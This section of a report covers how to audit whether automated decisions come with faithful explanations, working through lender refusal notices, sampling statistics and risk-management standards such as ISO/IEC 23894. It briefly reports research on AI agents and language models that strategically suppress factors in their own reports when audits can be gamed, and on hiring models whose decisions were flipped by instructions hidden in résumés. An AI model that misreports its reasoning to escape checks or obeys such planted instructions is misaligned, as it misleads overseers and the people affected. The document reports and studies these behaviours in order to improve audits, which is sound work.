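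Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 cases from five commercial language models to calculate which ratings would maximise a simulated agent's score. When checks depended on the ratings, the agent reported 63.1 per cent of factors truthfully and suppressed the rest. When checks were independent of the ratings, it reported every factor truthfully. Reserving 10 per cent of the budget for independent checks raised truthful reporting to about 98 per cent. Two other scoring formulas gave the same pattern.

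The figure of 63.1 per cent probably makes the agent look more honest than it was. When the researchers added a bonus, the agent exaggerated exactly 63.1 per cent of factors, which the researchers describe as having no influence. Most of the truthful reports without the bonus may therefore have been reports of zero influence for factors that had none. If so, the agent hid nearly all the factors that did have influence.

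A 10 per cent reserve is not always enough either. Zhang and colleagues prove only that a large enough reserve makes honesty better than reporting nothing. In their simulations, 10 per cent also made honesty better than the partly distorted reports they tried. But in the table's example, leaving out only postcode still beats honesty at 10 per cent, and the reserve would have to exceed about 13 per cent to prevent this. More replacements reduce the noise, so with ten per factor instead of three, a 10 per cent reserve would be enough.

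Real language models followed the incentive mainly when the prompt stated it explicitly. When the prompt gave the expected reward for each possible report, the models nearly always suppressed factors under one audit rule and reported truthfully under the other. They chose the truthful report much less often when the prompt only described the audit rule. In repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they moved in the predicted direction, but less clearly. The result may matter more for organisations than for current models, since a lender's staff can work out for themselves which omissions an auditor will never check.

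Zhang and colleagues also replaced factors one at a time, which misses the effects of combinations. For the invented applicant, resetting any single factor does not reverse the refusal. An auditor who looked only at the decision would therefore give every factor an influence of zero, and a report that no factor mattered would get a perfect score.

The choice of replacement also matters. In one of the paper's cases, a question said that Helen failed the mathematics part of a job interview while John did very well, then asked who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated the importance of gender as zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender information. An auditor who used the model's ratings to decide what to test would never have tested gender. However, the researchers alter gender in such questions by swapping the two people's identities.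 If the swap made Helen the one who did well, an unbiased model would also change its answer, so this case alone does not establish bias.

### Setting the rules for the lender's audit

The lender should specify its explanation method, including the settings, baseline, random seeds, measure of quality and rule for ties, before it makes the decisions that the auditor will examine. Hinns and colleagues add that limits on computing effort should be set in iterations, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware. They also recommend common standards for sectors such as banking, since a lender that writes its own specification can try several before declaring one.

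In the loan example, both counterfactuals that reverse the refusal change two factors, so a lender that promises to report the fewest changes can still leave out postcode. If the lender also declares that it will break ties in favour of the higher resulting score, it has to report debt ratio and postcode, which give 0.9, instead of debt ratio and employment, which give 0.2.

The auditor should draw cases at random from all refusals, after the notices have gone out. If the lender picks the cases, it can choose ones with complete notices. If it knows the cases in advance, it can prepare better notices for them. Where possible, the auditor should also get copies of the notices from the applicants, because the lender could have changed its own copies.

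In every case, the auditor should check some factors that the notice does not name. Suppose the lender's model uses 20 factors, each notice names two, and the auditor can make four checks per case. The auditor could test both stated reasons and two factors drawn at random from the other 18. The auditor would then test postcode in one case in nine on average, and would have a 99.7 per cent chance of testing it at least once in 50 cases. An auditor who tested only the stated reasons could review every refusal the lender had ever made without testing postcode.

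The draw can give some factors a higher chance than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to factors that are critical to safety or that earlier reports tended to leave out. Because postcode can stand in for race, the auditor could test it in every case and draw only the other unnamed factor at random. The lender may know this rule but should not learn which factors the auditor has drawn until it has issued the notice.

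## Auditing a system in use

The rules at the end of the previous section assume that an auditor can rerun an application refused last spring and get the same score. Researchers can do this easily because they trained the model, hold the data and change nothing between tests. At a lender, the model, the applicant's records and the staff may all have changed since the refusal notice went out.

### Repeating an old decision

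Suppose the invented lender retrains its model in May, and the penalty for the applicant's postcode falls from 1.0 to 0.2. An auditor who resubmits the April application in June gets a score of −0.8, which is still a refusal. The factors that lowered the score most are now debt ratio and short employment, the same two given in the notice. The notice appears faithful only because the auditor compared it with the retrained model instead of the one that made the decision.

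The lender can prevent this by storing a version number with every decision and keeping a working copy of each version for as long as its decisions are open to audit. If the lender rents a language model, the supplier may update or retire it, so the contract should fix the version and require the supplier to give warning of any change and keep old versions available for the same period. Prompts need version numbers too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of language models that screen job applicants, warns that changing the model, prompts, interface, screening rules or permissions can alter the behaviour on which an organisation based its approval.

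Even with the right version, the auditor needs the right inputs. Verma and colleagues count poor logging and incomplete documentation among the obstacles to AI audits, and report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. To make a refusal repeatable, the lender has to store:

- the values the model received, after other software had filled in missing fields and calculated ratios
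- the version of the model, the prompt and the explanation software
- the explanation method's settings, baseline and random seeds
- the score, as well as the decision
- the notice as the applicant received it

The first item is easy to get wrong. If the lender keeps only the application form, the auditor has to ask a credit bureau for the applicant's debts again, and those debts will have changed by then. The auditor should begin by rerunning a batch of stored cases unaltered. If an ordinary scoring model doesn't return the recorded scores, something is missing from the log, and the auditor should find it before testing any explanations.

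A log can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a register of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings had stopped exactly at the recording tool's size limit. Even if signed and protected against tampering, such a record would cover only part of the page. A lender's log that cuts off long prompts has the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it excludes.

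Rules and staff often act after the model, so the log needs a separate entry for each stage. Each entry should give the result and, where a person decided, the reasons that person noted at the time. An auditor can rerun a rule but can't rerun a loan officer's decision. With the lender's permission, the auditor could give several officers pairs of files that differ in one fact. This would show how officers treat such files in general, but not why one of them refused a particular applicant.

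A lender that buys its model may be unable to give an auditor the information the audit needs. In their April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators acknowledge that banks may not receive a supplier's code, data or methodology, but they still expect sound practice to include validating the product. The purchase contract should give an auditor the right to send an agreed number of altered applications to the version of the model that serves customers, and to see the explanation method's settings. A supplier worried that its model will be copied could run the auditor's tests itself while the auditor watches.

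Loan files contain personal data, so the lender may be unwilling to release copies and may have to delete old files. The auditor can work in a secure workspace at the lender and take away only the results. The lender can also set its retention schedule to keep a random sample of refusals until the audit is over.

Masking the data is a poorer solution. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools on credit records, but their data provider required them to mask some of the feature descriptions, so they could not translate the tools' output into the reasons lenders put in notices. Similarly, an auditor cannot check whether a notice should have mentioned the postcode without knowing which column contains it.

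No record or contract term can provide a list of the factors that truly drive a system's decisions. The closest substitute is a contractual right to take test models with deliberately built-in decision factors and connect them to a copy of the notice software in use.

### How many notices to test

If the auditor draws 299 notices at random from a year's refusals and none fails, the auditor can report with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of all notices were faulty, the chance of drawing 299 good ones would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Again assuming no failures, a sample of 59 would be enough to rule out a rate of 5 per cent, but ruling out 0.1 per cent would take 2,995.

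If six of the 299 notices fail, the estimated failure rate is 2.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. A lender could accurately report the result by quoting the estimate, and so could a critic by quoting the upper limit.

The auditor's workload depends on the number of queries as well as the number of notices. If the auditor tests four factors in each case and tries 20 replacement values for each factor, 299 cases require 4 × 20 × 299 = 23,920 queries. At one query per second, that takes less than seven hours. For a language model whose answers vary, the auditor might run each altered version 50 times, as Matton and colleagues did. That would require 1,196,000 queries and take almost 14 days at that speed. If each query cost one cent, the bill would rise from about $239 to $11,960.

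For an additive model that returns its score, the auditor needs only one replacement per factor to find that factor's exact effect, so 1,196 queries are enough. Twenty replacements may be too few for a complicated model that returns only decisions. If one in ten replacement values for a factor would reverse the decision, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of the 20 will.

The 1 per cent figure also applies only to refusals as a whole. If car loans make up 5 per cent of refusals, the sample will contain about 15 of them. Finding no failures among 15 notices rules out only failure rates above about 18 per cent. An auditor who wants the same assurance for car loans has to draw 299 car-loan refusals.

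The test also makes mistakes. If it detects only four in five faulty notices, a clean sample of 299 shows that the true rate of faulty notices is below 1.25 per cent, not 1 per cent. If it wrongly fails 2 per cent of good notices, a lender whose notices are all faithful can expect about six failures in a sample that size. The auditor can estimate both error rates by running the test on models with known drivers. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that audit reports include the false-alarm rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance.

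### What counts as a failed notice

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees which notices have failed. However, the invented lender's original notice, which cites debt ratio and short employment but omits postcode, passes under some reasonable definitions of faithfulness and fails under others.

| A notice fails if... | Does this one fail? |
|---|---|
| a factor it states had no effect on the score | No |
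| resetting the stated factors would not reverse the refusal | No |
| it omits a factor that lowered the score more than one it states, compared with the neutral baseline | Yes |
| it omits a factor on which the applicant fell further behind people who just pass than on one it states | No |
| it omits any factor that lowered the score | Yes |

If 3 per cent of the lender's notices were like this one and the rest were complete, its failure rate would be zero or 3 per cent depending on the definition. The parties can therefore apply a pass mark of "at most 1 per cent" only after they have chosen a definition.

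No definition is generally accepted, partly because the legal rules on reasons prescribe no test and Regulation B allows more than one baseline. People also disagree about the right level of detail. A model may have separate features for mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late, while a notice might combine them as "late mortgage payments". Blattner and colleagues write that whether such differences matter depends on the context and on policy judgements outside their study. The last definition in the table would be too strict for most uses because it counts even negligible omissions.

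For now, the lender and the auditor have to write their own definition, so lenders that pass may have met different standards. The definition should specify the baseline, the smallest omission that counts, the largest acceptable share of failures, and whether the estimate or the upper limit of its range must stay below that share. With a maximum of 3 per cent, a result of six failures in 299 would pass on the estimate but fail on the upper limit.

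### Credit: tools for writing refusal notices

The study by Blattner and colleagues is unusual because it tested commercial explanation tools. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran it with researchers at Stanford's business school. Seven technology companies applied their tools to the same credit models, and the researchers added several open-source tools to the comparison.

The four shared models were a logistic regression (a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes), an XGBoost model, a small neural network with few features and a complex neural network with hundreds. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. All the models were built from the same credit-bureau records, which covered a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

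Because nobody knew which features truly drove the predictions, the researchers used two indirect tests. The first took the features that a tool had named for a refused applicant and checked whether other applicants with similar values for those features were also likely to be refused. The second changed those features in the applicant's favour and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell more than when the researchers made the same kind of change to random features or to closely correlated ones.

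The second test is much stronger because, unlike the first, it can detect when a stated reason merely occurs alongside the real one, as short employment did at the second invented lender.

Some tools did better than both the random and the correlated features, but others did no better than the random ones. A lender therefore cannot rely on a tool just because a specialist company sells it. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models. No tool was best at every task in the study, which also covered discrimination and changing economic conditions.

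The tools that did well in these tests also tended to identify the same drivers, especially after the researchers allowed for correlated features. On complex models, most of the remaining disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as the separate counts of late mortgage payments. This suggests that much of the disagreement between good tools is over which of several related features matters, rather than over the broader driver.

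Blattner and colleagues stress that their results are relative. They could show that the features a tool identified mattered more than others, but not that they mattered most. Their models had also gone through far less testing and revision than a lender's would. An auditor could still use the comparison with correlated features at a real lender, because it requires only queries to the model, not a list of its true drivers.

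### Medicine: heat maps on chest X-rays

In medicine, the best-known tests compare the place an explanation marks with the place a doctor would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) evaluated seven methods that produce heat maps of the areas supposedly behind a model's diagnosis. Radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions on the X-rays, and the researchers measured how well each heat map matched the outlines. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines to provide a human benchmark.

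GradCAM generally located the conditions better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. GradCAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small areas and complicated shapes, and did better when the model was more confident. These results matter to any doctor who wants to use a heat map to find an abnormality.

However, these scores measure how well a heat map matches the radiologists' outlines, not whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a model recognises a collapsed lung by the drain already inserted to treat it. A faithful heat map would highlight the drain and score worse than an unfaithful one that always highlighted the edge of the lung, because the radiologists outlined the lung. A poor score can therefore mean that the heat map is wrong about the model, or that the map is right and the model relies on the wrong part of the X-ray.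 To find out which, the auditor would have to edit the drain out of the X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changed.

Later work tested heat maps against the model's predictions. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, made subtle changes to medical images and compared the effects on predictions and heat maps. A good heat map should change when the prediction does and otherwise stay much the same. Seven common methods did poorly on both counts. The researchers could also make a commercial prototype less accurate without affecting its heat maps. These results are evidence of unfaithfulness that comparing heat maps with a radiologist's outline could not provide. However, the researchers designed the changes to expose weaknesses, so the results do not give a failure rate for ordinary X-rays.

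### Hiring: résumés and reasons

Roy and colleagues built test cases whose contents they knew. For each of 14 jobs, they had a language model write a résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. They then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés in all. Four other language models each assessed every résumé 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations.

When the researchers asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, the models reliably detected additions but were much less reliable at detecting removals of required qualifications. They detected between 26 per cent (MiniMax-M3) and 87 per cent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of these removals. An employer that used these markings as reasons could misinform rejected applicants about their own résumés.

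In a second study, the researchers tried to reverse decisions, either through requests from users who lacked permission or through instructions hidden in a résumé. They examined 2,191 pairs of assessments in which the original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The decision changed in 93 pairs, and all 93 had new problems in the justification. For example, a model might mark a missing qualification as met, or give reasons that contradicted its decision. The decision stayed the same in the other 2,098 pairs, but eight of those had new problems in the justification.

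The résumé gave no grounds for the new decision, which makes the 100 per cent figure less surprising. The eight other cases are more useful to an auditor because they show that an employer monitoring only decisions would miss some changes in the reasons it records.

Roy and colleagues checked whether justifications were consistent with the résumé and the permissions in force. They state that this does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation. In their tests of names, they found no statistically significant effect of surnames linked to disadvantaged castes and tribes, but some individual scores differed sharply. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored two versions of a surgeon's résumé at 30 and 70 when only the surname differed. If the model justified the lower score by citing a qualification that the résumé did lack, the justification would pass a consistency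 check even if the surname had caused the difference. An auditor would have to have the model score both versions repeatedly to rule out random variation.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, also studied justifications, using 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Five models explained the same decision about people with different names, and their explanations varied in length, tone and certainty. But the models only had to justify decisions stated in the prompts, so their explanations could not be faithful accounts of decisions they had made themselves.

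Veldanda estimated faithfulness roughly, by asking each model to justify the opposite decision too and measuring how much the two texts differed. A model that invented convincing reasons for both decisions could score well. Veldanda calls the measure an unvalidated heuristic. The study left out factual correctness because checking it would have required known answers or expert labels. It is useful for comparing how polite or complete a system's explanations are for different groups, which an auditor should report separately from faithfulness.

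### Who could do the work

Banks already employ model validators, who check models that other staff have built. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes their work as "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An explanation audit needs all three. But the guidance mentions interpretability measures only as one possible way to assess whether a model is sound, and it contains no test for refusal notices.

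The guidance also gives validators little reason to start. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a false notice counts mainly if it could cost the bank money, for instance through a fine. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the regulator's 2011 guidance on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

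Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) correctly report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the new guidance leaves generative AI out of scope. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but under the same footnote a bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for such tools. The regulators also planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems.

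A refusal can fall partly outside this guidance. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, scores the remaining applicants with a statistical model and has a language model write the refusal letters. The guidance covers the scoring model. It excludes the bankruptcy rule because a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it does not count as a model, and it excludes the language model because it is generative AI. A validator who followed only the guidance could therefore approve the scoring model without reading any of the letters.

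Under the guidance, internal auditors generally evaluate whether model risk management is rigorous and do not repeat the validators' work. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti, considers organisations that have no validators. It suggests that internal auditors could then add an explanation method such as LIME or SHAP to the system themselves, probably with outside help. This could reveal a problem with the model, but someone else would have to test whether the explanation was faithful, because the auditor would have produced it.

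Damen and colleagues point out that programming is not a core skill for internal auditors. Statistics matters just as much, as their example of a credit model shows. The model is right about 74 per cent of 200 test loans, and they then use LIME and SHAP to explain its predictions. But 165 of the 200 borrowers repaid, so approving everyone would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time. A competent auditor should notice this before studying the explanations, because even a faithful one would describe a poor way to predict default.

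Outside auditors have fewer ties to the people whose work they check, but the client usually chooses and pays them. Verma and colleagues add that an external audit after launch may come too late to prevent some of the harm. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls and pays the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator would still get a low grade if the only evidence were logs that the lender could have edited.

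The question about shared components matters when auditors use language models to read thousands of letters. Suppose the lender's checking software and the auditor's language model each miss a share p of faulty letters, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss the same fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of faults, they will both miss 4 per cent when their errors are unrelated, 12 per cent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 per cent when it is 1, in which case the auditor's model adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of copies is worth no more than two independent checkers.

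Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a second agent from the same model family as checker, would reveal only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle find. That figure depends on assumed values for how often the two agents fail for the same reason and how often the internal team reports what it finds, so it only illustrates the problem. A person who repeats some of the checks by hand shares no components with either agent but may still miss the same difficult cases.

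An audit team therefore needs people who can run the tests, understand sampling and know the rules on refusal notices. The team also has to question the staff responsible for the system. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies have independent auditors ask developers to explain their work without help from AI, and halt the work if nobody can. An auditor could similarly ask the lender's staff how the software chooses two reasons from four factors. If nobody can answer, the auditor can record that as a finding before querying the software.

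The lender could give each group the work it is best placed to do. Its validators would test the explanation method before launch and after every version change. Its internal auditors would check that those tests took place and that the logs make it possible to repeat a decision. An outside auditor, whose fee does not depend on the result, would then draw the 299 notices and send the report to the board and the lender's managers at the same time.

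## Where an explanation audit fits in ISO/IEC 23894

When the outside auditor reports that six of the lender's 299 notices failed, the board has to decide whether that is acceptable and, if not, what to change. ISO/IEC 23894 describes a process for making such decisions about AI. It builds on ISO 31000:2018, the general risk management standard, and uses the same clause structure, so a risk manager who already follows ISO 31000 can check the matching clause for additional guidance on AI. Often there is none, as in the implementation clause of CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition with identical text, which is a single sentence stating that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies.

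The standard is meant for any organisation that develops, produces, deploys or uses AI, and each can adapt it to its circumstances. It gives recommendations and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify an organisation against it. If a lender advertises its "compliance with ISO/IEC 23894", outsiders can therefore check very little about that claim.

### What the standard includes about explainability

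ISO/IEC 23894 lists "Transparency and explainability" (A.12) in its annex of common objectives for AI and "Lack of transparency and explainability" (B.3) in its annex of common risk sources, which can give rise to risk alone or in combination. Neither heading refers to whether an explanation is true. Both appear in the standard's table of contents and in the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*.

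A lender that took the word "lack" literally could buy software that attaches a chart of reasons to every refusal, then treat this risk source as resolved. If the charts were wrong, applicants would get false information, which can be worse than none. The lender should list unfaithful explanations as a separate risk source.

Table 1 of the standard applies the principles of ISO 31000 to AI. Under the principle of inclusiveness, it recommends involving stakeholders, who can help to identify the goals of explainability and describe how to achieve them. An organisation can also tailor its reporting to different readers, such as regulators, business owners and "model risk evaluators". The table's examples do not include refused applicants, but it also notes that automated decisions can affect stakeholders directly and that stakeholders can help to define fairness.

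The hypothetical lender could ask former applicants and a fair-lending group what its notices should include. The applicants might prefer a comparison with people who only just pass, while the fair-lending group might want the notice to name every large factor that can stand in for race. Their answers would help the lender choose what to claim in its notices, but only a test can establish whether the claim is true.

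In another table, on an organisation's internal context, ISO/IEC 23894 warns that AI tools and libraries let people build systems without fully understanding the technology. This applies to explanation software too. An analyst can install SHAP and produce a chart within minutes without knowing which baseline SHAP used.

### The lender's audit, clause by clause

Clause 6 contains the risk management process. It names the steps, but the lender and its auditor have to supply the tests, figures and remedies.

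Clause 6.3, on scope, context and criteria, recommends an inventory of the places where an organisation develops or uses AI. The lender's inventory would include the scoring model and the language model that words the letters. The software that selects the reasons may not count as AI, but it also belongs in the scope because clause 4 recommends considering the whole system with all its technologies. This scope is wider than that of the US banking guidance, under which a validator could approve the scoring model without reading any letters.

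The lender then sets its risk criteria, the levels against which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable (6.3.4). It could decide that a notice fails if it omits a factor that lowered the score, relative to the neutral baseline applicant, by more than a factor it states, and that the upper limit of the 95 per cent range for the failure rate must not exceed 3 per cent. Under clause 5.1, the governing body defines the overall appetite for risk and delegates risk assessment and treatment to management. The board should approve the pass mark, because the managers responsible for the notices may otherwise choose one they expect to meet.

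Clause 6.4.2, on identifying risks, has five specific headings.

| Heading in the standard | What the lender could record |
|---|---|
| Assets and their value | Applicants' trust and the lender's permission to lend |
| Risk sources | Notice software that has no wording for postcode, SHAP calculations with too few samples, a newly retrained model |
| Potential events and outcomes | An applicant receives a notice that omits a principal reason |
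| Controls | Validators test the notice software on models with known drivers before launch |
| Consequences | An applicant pays off debts and still can't get a loan, the lender breaks Regulation B, or nobody notices that postcode is standing in for race |

Separating sources from events helps the lender choose the right repair. If it recorded only "inaccurate SHAP values" as the risk, it might buy a better explanation method while the notice software kept leaving out postcode.

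Clause 6.4.3 divides risk analysis into consequences and likelihood. The audit's failure rate of 2.0 per cent is an estimate of likelihood. If the lender refuses 20,000 people a year, it probably sends about 400 faulty notices, but the number could be anywhere from 140 to 860.

The failure rate does not measure consequences. Suppose four of the six faulty notices omitted postcode and the other two omitted a short credit history. The auditor should report these groups separately, because the missing postcodes may conceal discrimination. The auditor could also measure one consequence directly by improving each application as its faulty notice suggests and counting how many the model would still decline.

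Under clause 6.4.4, the lender compares the result with its criterion. The result fails because the upper limit of the range, 4.3 per cent, is above 3 per cent. With 299 notices, it would have passed only if there had been three failures or fewer. Three failures would have given an upper limit of 2.9 per cent.

This test is harsh for a sample of that size. A lender whose true failure rate was 2 per cent, well inside the limit, would have only a 15 per cent chance of passing. With about 2,000 notices, the chance would rise to around 80 per cent. The lender and the auditor should agree on the sample size beforehand, because otherwise the lender could keep drawing samples until one passed.

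Treatment comes next, in clause 6.5. Lenders attach a standard phrase, called a reason code, to each factor. The four postcodes may be missing because this lender's software has no code for postcode and prints the next factor instead, in which case adding a code would fix the problem. The missing credit histories might come from random error in the SHAP calculation, which the lender could reduce by using more samples. Replacing the model with one that people can read directly would remove the need for sampling but would not supply the missing code.

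A more drastic option is to remove postcode from the model. The lender would no longer have to report postcode, but a retrained model might give more weight to something correlated with it, such as the applicant's local branch. The auditor would need to test the new model's notices from the beginning. Whatever the treatment, the lender needs a new random sample afterwards, because correcting six letters doesn't show whether the rest are faithful.

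A lender could also choose a treatment that makes the problem harder to see. If it measured the risk by counting complaints, it could rewrite the letters in a warmer, more convincing style and record a success when complaints fell, even though the letters were as unfaithful as before.

Clause 6.6 covers monitoring and review, which according to the standard is especially important for AI because the systems change, sometimes without anyone deliberately altering them. The validators' tests after each version change belong under this clause. A yearly sample of real notices is not enough if the lender retrains its model every quarter, because a sample of 299 would contain only about 75 notices from each version. If none of those 75 failed, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 3.9 per cent for that version.

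The last step is recording and reporting (6.7). Besides its decision logs, the lender should keep the criterion and the date it was set, how the auditor drew the sample, and every result, including those from samples that failed. If managers accept the remaining faults, the record should list those faults and the managers' reasons for accepting them. Clause 6.1 recommends passing lessons from individual projects up to higher levels of the organisation, which matters here because the lender's credit card division may use the same notice software.

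A supplier may refuse to let the auditor query its model. The standard recommends recording contractual and intellectual property restrictions that limit how far an organisation can track the use of its AI systems. By the same reasoning, the lender should record which tests the supplier prevented, so that nobody later assumes an untested factor passed.

### Whose risk counts

The process leaves the organisation to decide what is at risk. In ISO 31000, and therefore in ISO/IEC 23894, risk involves a positive or negative deviation from the organisation's objectives. According to a note in the standard, other standards count only negative outcomes, such as injuries, and this difference often causes confusion. Deussen (2022), who edited the standard, presented definitions of risk as a spectrum in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* and included the question "What is at risk?"

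The answer matters to refused applicants. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 400 people who get a faulty notice complains, and each complaint costs the lender $2,000. The expected cost is $8,000 a year. If repairing the software would cost $50,000 and the lender cares only about this year's profit, it could follow every step of the process and still leave the notices as they are, without counting the effect on the 396 people who didn't complain.

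But if the lender adopts transparency and explainability as a separate objective and defines it to include faithful notices, all 400 faulty notices are deviations from that objective, whether or not anyone complains. The decision that matters most to applicants therefore comes before the risk assessment, when the lender writes down its objectives. An auditor should ask to see them before accepting that the risk is low.

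ISO/IEC 23894 recommends considering effects on stakeholders, and its guidance on human and cultural factors mentions fairness and human rights. It also lists legal duties as part of an organisation's external context, so a lender that wants to obey the law has to treat a breach of Regulation B as a risk even when no applicant notices it. The standard gives applicants less protection from harm that the law allows. For instance, Regulation B permits the comparison with people who only just pass, which can keep postcode off the notice, and ISO/IEC 23894 leaves the lender to decide how much that omission matters.

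### The AI Act and its own risk management standard

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The lender's 3 per cent criterion would fit this pattern, although the article does not require a threshold for explanations.

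CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, first adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged, approving it on February 12, 2024 as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. Their members had until August of that year to make it a national standard. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, adopting it unmodified would help build trust in AI through explainability, among other qualities.

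ISO/IEC 23894 is a European standard, but that does not connect it to the AI Act. A company is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements only if it follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal for that purpose. CEN and CENELEC are writing a different standard, EN 18228, for risk management under the Act. That project began on April 9, 2024, according to DIN, the German standards body. CEN and CENELEC had approved the text of ISO/IEC 23894 less than two months earlier.

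The scope of the draft *AI Risk Management* explains why CEN-CENELEC needed a second document. The draft follows product safety principles, under which a manufacturer looks for hazards in a product and reduces them before selling it. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

| | ISO/IEC 23894 | Draft EN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
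| Meaning of risk | Positive or negative deviation from the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights |
| Type of text | Guidance | Requirements and guidance |
| Acceptable level of risk | The organisation sets its own criteria | The provider must set objective criteria, but the draft gives no levels |

Under the draft's definitions, someone can interfere with a fundamental right without causing any loss and without the affected person knowing. This would help an auditor who wanted the 396 silent applicants to count, but the auditor would still have to show that a false notice interferes with a particular right, for example by concealing discrimination or misstating how the lender used someone's data. The draft offers some support by mentioning lack of access to the rights to explanation and to contest decisions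 as a possible sign that people are vulnerable.

The draft has a separate clause on testing, with headings for a test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting, none of which mentions explanations. A rule on explanations would fit better in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a companion draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The risk management draft cites it, and CEN opened it for comment on May 28, 2026.

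The draft and Article 9 might not catch the error in the invented lender's notice, because both concern providers. A lender that builds a scoring model for its own use can be a provider, but one that buys a model is usually a deployer. If the lender bought the model and its own staff left postcode out of the letters, the supplier's risk management could be faultless. ISO/IEC 23894 is more useful here because it also covers organisations that deploy or use AI. The supplier could follow the European standard for the model, and the lender could follow the international one for its letters.

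EN 18228 is still a draft and may change before it is published. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version in December and sent it to the European Commission with a revised scope before the public enquiry, which began on May 7, 2026. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), people can comment on the German and English version until November 11. CEN and CENELEC list March 30, 2027 as the publication date, about eight months before the duties for credit models begin.

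No revision of ISO/IEC 23894 appears to be under way. A May 2026 copy of the Serbian standards institute's record lists the 2023 edition as published and shows no successor. ISO does have a working group on revising ISO 31000, but a new edition would not automatically change ISO/IEC 23894, which cites the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 by date. When a reference is dated, only the cited edition applies. Risk managers could therefore for some time be using an AI standard whose clauses follow an outdated edition of ISO 31000.

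New guidance could also appear in a separate document. A proposal for guidance on generative AI risks, which BSI published for comment, identifies gaps in existing standards, including ISO/IEC 23894. It argues that holding people responsible for risks at stages of a system's life that they can't control is inefficient. For example, a lender that rents a language model can't retrain it to give faithful reasons.

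### Why a certificate does not settle the matter

Companies more often advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. These requirements let an independent body check whether an organisation meets them and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024), from the committee that also wrote ISO/IEC 23894, calls ISO/IEC 42001 foundational.

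ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on how to do so. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. The lender could use this guidance to record what happens to people who receive false reasons, then include those effects among the consequences in its risk assessment. This would partly make up for ISO/IEC 23894's focus on the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

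A certificate confirms that the organisation's management system meets the requirements, not that each of its products works. Suppose the lender's procedure is for a manager to read 50 refusal letters every quarter and judge whether the reasons are clear. The manager could do this on time, record the results and deal with every unclear letter. The lender could still earn its certificate if postcode was a reason for the refusals and all 50 letters omitted it, because the manager could not discover the omission by reading them.

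The certificate would be more useful if the procedure included an explanation audit. The certifier could then check that the lender had drawn its sample at random, applied its criterion and acted on failures. But the lender might have decided that a failure rate of 10 per cent was acceptable, and the certificate would not show that. Someone who wants to know whether the notices are faithful should ask for the audit report, including its definition of a failed notice and its results. They should also check that the certificate covers the lending system, since an organisation can certify only part of its work.

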